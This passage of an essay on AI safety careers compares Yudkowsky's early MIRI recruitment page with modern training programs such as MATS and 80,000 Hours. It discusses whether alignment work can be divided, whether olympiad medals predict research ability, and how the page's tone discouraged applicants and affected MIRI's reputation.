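Most people seeking AI safety career advice will now find it outside MIRI. In its guide *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, describes three kinds of reader who are already well placed to enter the field. Strong software engineers can apply immediately for jobs contributing to experiments; a background in machine learning helps but isn't required. People who could get into one of the top ten doctoral programs in machine learning are on track to lead research. Those with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical work.

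These standards are still high, but readers can judge whether they meet them from ordinary evidence, such as a job history or a university offer, without guessing how they compare with the best programmers in the world. The doctorate that Yudkowsky joked about on the page is now one of the recommended routes.

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, recruits more broadly. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invited "ambitious people from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" and announced a move to three rounds a year. Applicants could choose among tracks that included experiments, theory, policy, computer security, biosecurity and founding new organizations. Those who passed the first stage then applied to work with particular mentors.

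The support is generous by 2009 standards. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. Each fellow also has a research manager, who may help with anything from a stalled project to job applications, according to *Applying to MATS*. After the main program, which lasts 10 to 12 weeks, fellows can apply to continue with funding for another 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the recent acceptance rate for this extension at roughly 80 percent.

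Getting into the field is now much harder. The best-known fellowships attract thousands of applicants a round for far fewer places, but they invite people to apply first and select among them afterward, as Salamon had proposed.

MATS reports that 75 percent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its researchers produced more than 215 publications in four years. The employment figure covers only people who had already been admitted, so it doesn't measure an applicant's odds of finding a job. Yudkowsky would probably object to the publication count. In *AGI Ruin* he complained that people entered AI safety to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought the field had no way to recognize real progress, and that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise" and drown out the little progress made elsewhere.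 On that view, a program that trains more people could do harm even if all of them find jobs.

For people who are not yet ready for a fellowship, the advice is to learn in stages. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests starting with a technical course from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, and then deciding which problems to work on before choosing which skills to learn. It warns that training and finding a job will take about a year, and that readers should make sure they can afford it. Its author thinks people are more likely to find jobs by talking to those already in the field than through job boards.

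Job boards show how far AI safety work has spread beyond research. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyzed three years of AI safety jobs listed by 80,000 Hours. Information security appeared to be very important at AI laboratories, and employers often wanted research skills combined with others, such as management, software engineering or policy. For leadership positions, they most often wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research and technical skills were not very important.

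## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Yudkowsky's page and today's training programs partly address different jobs, so both can be right in some of their advice. They still differ on whether newcomers can do useful work without understanding everything, whether anyone can spot talent early, and how harmful it is to scare people off.

### Can the work be divided?

The argument for a tiny team assumed that people would design an AI by hand, along the lines of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. He had dropped that design by about 2009, when he told a LessWrong reader that it was "out the window, of course." But in the same discussion he still wanted to pack as much genius as he could into "a very small group."

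Some readers doubted that even a hand-built AI required this. One argued that if you trust someone to build a Friendly AI carefully, you should also trust them to pick out sub-problems and recognize when someone has solved one. For example, anyone could try to build a component that combines and generalizes concepts, and the people responsible for safety would review the best attempts before using one. Yudkowsky's best answer is probably that the review is the hard part, because a component can work well alone and still be wrong for the whole system.

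Developers now build AI by training a large network on data, and they have a working model long before anyone understands how it works. That makes it much easier to split up research. One person can test whether a model deceives its users while another studies its internal activity and a third retrains a copy to see what changes. They don't need to understand each other's methods, because they all start from the same model and a mistake usually spoils an experiment without changing the model. MATS fellows could hardly have published so much work begun in such short programs if each had first had to master the whole problem.

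Theoretical work can be split up too, once somebody has stated a problem exactly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives an example from pure mathematics. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a separate system, Harmonic's Aristotle, translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Whoever checks a proof this way doesn't need to know how the prover found it. But one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to find out whether the result is new or worth having.

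Alignment research has the same difficulty, and on this point Yudkowsky's view still holds. Somebody has to decide whether the results of a hundred sound papers, taken together, make an AI safe to run, and that person needs to understand how those results fit together. Yudkowsky asked for this understanding from everyone on the core team. With trained models, the requirement seems to apply to far fewer researchers, though perhaps just as strictly.

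A fair test would be to give a model a flaw that no single line of investigation could reveal. Several teams would each investigate one aspect of the model and report to a coordinator, while one small team investigated everything. If the separate teams kept missing flaws that the small team found, Yudkowsky's argument would apply to trained models too.

### Can ability be recognized early?

Yudkowsky looked to olympiad medals because nobody had experience of the job itself. In the 2009 discussion, a doctoral student questioned this. The student remembered plenty of "superstars" at the International Olympiad in Informatics and had met equally brilliant people at Google, but had learned from doctoral work that skill at small problems doesn't necessarily carry over to AI research, where people have to build up a body of work, see analogies between theories and predict which direction will be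 most fruitful.

Some eminent mathematicians have drawn a similar distinction. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* cites a lecture on how contests differ from mathematical practice, which Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, gave at the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also quotes another mathematician, who thought that young people serious about the subject would "lose nothing by ignoring" the olympiad.

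The argument resumed in 2012 in the comments on *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, where one person asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The commenter had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in the first round late and incomplete, or nearly so, and did not think the questions had required serious skill. Two former teammates were now studying medicine "to make money," so a medal did not seem to be much evidence of altruism either.

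Someone from the institute asked in reply for a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for undergraduates) or a top SAT mathematics score at an early age. One suggestion was original research. But few teenagers have done any, and another commenter pointed out that an adviser may have chosen the problem and planned the route to the answer for those who have. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone suggested that distinguished mathematicians could predict more from a few hours' conversation with a student than from contest scores. That may be true, but very few students could arrange such a conversation.

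The most careful defense of medals evidently came from Paul Christiano, since it answers a remark about his influence on the institute. He thought contests missed most people of comparable ability but produced far fewer false positives than almost any other measure available before a research career begins. He also called himself "a very marginal IMO medalist" who would have missed out if things had gone slightly differently.

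Research on medalists supports much of what he said. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used IMO records to study who later advanced mathematics, and found that people who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of doing so. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018) describes an earlier version of the study, which followed thousands of contestants from 1981 to 2000. Even among these teenagers, who were all good enough to compete, contestants were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, be heavily cited and even win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honors, with each extra point they scored.

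Opportunity mattered as well. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. A recruiter who looks only for talent and offers no training or support would probably waste some of that talent.

A more recent review seems at first to contradict this. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) looked at top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people.

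The Fields Medal shows how both findings can be true. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that 11 of the 34 people who had won the medal since 1990 were former IMO gold medalists. That is a remarkably large share, since only the top twelfth of IMO contestants receive gold. A recruiter would therefore have good reason to seek out gold medalists, but rejecting everyone else would have excluded the other 23 Fields Medalists.

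None of this research measured success in AI safety, which may depend on different abilities. The value of contest skill has also changed, because a research team no longer needs to hire medalists to get contest problems solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six IMO problems, a gold-medal score. AI has since gone far beyond contest mathematics. A medal is still evidence of the ability of the teenager who won it.

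The training programs could find out how much medals matter for their own work. They would need to record contest results when people apply, admit some promising applicants who have none, and have reviewers who don't know the applicants' backgrounds judge the research a few years later.

### Whom did the page scare off?

The page had discouraged some commenters in the 2009 discussion. One had since met people who thought the commenter might be useful after all, and had "submitted an application today." Another had talked to many people outside the institute and reported that almost all of them had the same mistaken impression of who could be useful to it. The page had supported that impression for this commenter.

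In a different LessWrong discussion, a reader remembered something by Yudkowsky that gave the strong impression that anyone with an IQ below 9,000 should just give the institute money. Someone suggested the page's title, and the reader confirmed it. The reader later explained that the number was an interpretation and that the article probably hadn't mentioned IQ. By then the reader was hoping to find "some VERY far removed sub-sub-problem" to work on.

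These accounts show that the page put off some people who wanted to help. They don't show what fraction of readers it put off, or whether those people were capable. Readers who left for good weren't there to comment, and readers who correctly decided the job was beyond them had little reason to. One critic, who thought the page smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us," also conceded that Yudkowsky, unlike most readers, constantly met people who thought Friendly AI was easy.

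Even without a real rate, we can work out what the rates would have to be for the page to do more good than harm. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 people read the page, 10 are suitable, and all 1,000 would apply if nothing discouraged them. Each application takes an hour to assess.

| Unsuitable readers deterred | Suitable readers deterred | Applications left | Suitable applicants left | Hours saved per suitable reader lost |
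|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 109 | 10 | None lost |
| 90% | 30% | 106 | 7 | 298 |
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 80% | 497 | 2 | 63 |

The top row shows how Yudkowsky expected the page to work. He thought the right people needed only a hint, so scaring people away would lose no one suitable. In the next row, the institute saves 894 hours but loses three suitable people, which is worthwhile only if a suitable applicant is worth less than 298 hours of a reviewer's time. That is under two months of work, which is very little for someone who might help to save the world. If reviewers can reject most applications in five minutes, as Salamon's call implied, the threshold drops to about 25 hours.

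In the bottom row, confident people ignore the warning and modest people believe it. The suitable share of the institute's applicants then falls from 1 percent with no page to 0.4 percent with it. There is some reason to worry about this. Yudkowsky told the man with the chemistry degree in person that there was no hope, and the man argued back. In the 2012 discussion, another commenter guessed that many people who did well on the Putnam attributed it to luck and so would not respond to an invitation addressed to people who had done well. This commenter suggested collecting details from everyone interested, or naming a score above which people should write in even if they thought they had been lucky.

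A better argument for the page than saving time is that it may have protected the institute from some of its reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers accept every suitable applicant and, by mistake, 1 percent of the unsuitable ones. Without the page, they hire ten suitable people and about ten unsuitable ones. With it, on the figures in the second row, they hire seven suitable people and about one unsuitable one. If a single weak member could ruin the project, the smaller group is clearly better. For a fellowship where a weak member wastes a stipend and some of a mentor's time, the three extra suitable people are probably worth the nine or so extra unsuitable ones.

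Yudkowsky's belief that suitable people were extremely rare counts against the page here. If only one of the 1,000 readers was suitable, and the page had a 30 percent chance of deterring a suitable reader, it could easily have lost the only person who could do the job.

A program with thousands of applicants could measure these rates today. It could show half its website visitors a stern description of the work and the other half an encouraging one, then compare how many strong and weak applications each version produced.

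### What the tone cost

Kaufman came across the page while asking machine learning researchers what they thought about the risks of superintelligence. Many did not know that anyone was working on these risks. Others associated the subject mainly with Yudkowsky, MIRI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kaufman reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that one researcher had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For example, the researcher pointed to the page as "clearly written by a crank." Kaufman himself had at first taken it for a parody.

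Kaufman offered Yudkowsky two descriptions of the page, an old scientific paper or something he was retracting, and Yudkowsky said it was more like the first. His answer is therefore little evidence of which parts he still believed. He also didn't address the tone, which had made the page look like the work of a crank.

This is one researcher's reaction, and the tone may not have been the main problem. The same person reacted just as badly to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a technical paper. They thought Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence was worthless, so a politer job advertisement would probably not have impressed them.

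Yudkowsky had defended his general attitude in 2009, when a commenter attacked him for having no relevant degree and no published mathematics. He said he had little patience for academia's "dimwit status games." He admitted that some smart people would refuse to deal with him, but said others were more relaxed, "so why not just deal with them instead?" This attitude is reasonable for a team of five or ten. One participant replied that they also disliked status games but could ignore them because, unlike Yudkowsky, they needed no outside funding. Another thought that good technical papers would do more than the book on rationality he was writing to attract the one-in-a-million people he wanted.

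His defense also leaves out other people who work on AI risk. The researcher Kaufman met had a low opinion of Yudkowsky and applied it to a whole movement, though most of its members had nothing to do with the page. Yudkowsky could choose to do without academics who disliked his manner, but he also made that choice for people who later needed to persuade those academics.

Surveys that asked machine learning researchers why they took the risks seriously or dismissed them could show how common this reaction was. The page might also matter more than its age and purpose would warrant, because it is easy to evaluate. Kaufman brought it up in 2017, when it was 14 years old, because he found it much easier to evaluate than Yudkowsky's more recent work and wondered whether it should affect his view of MIRI.
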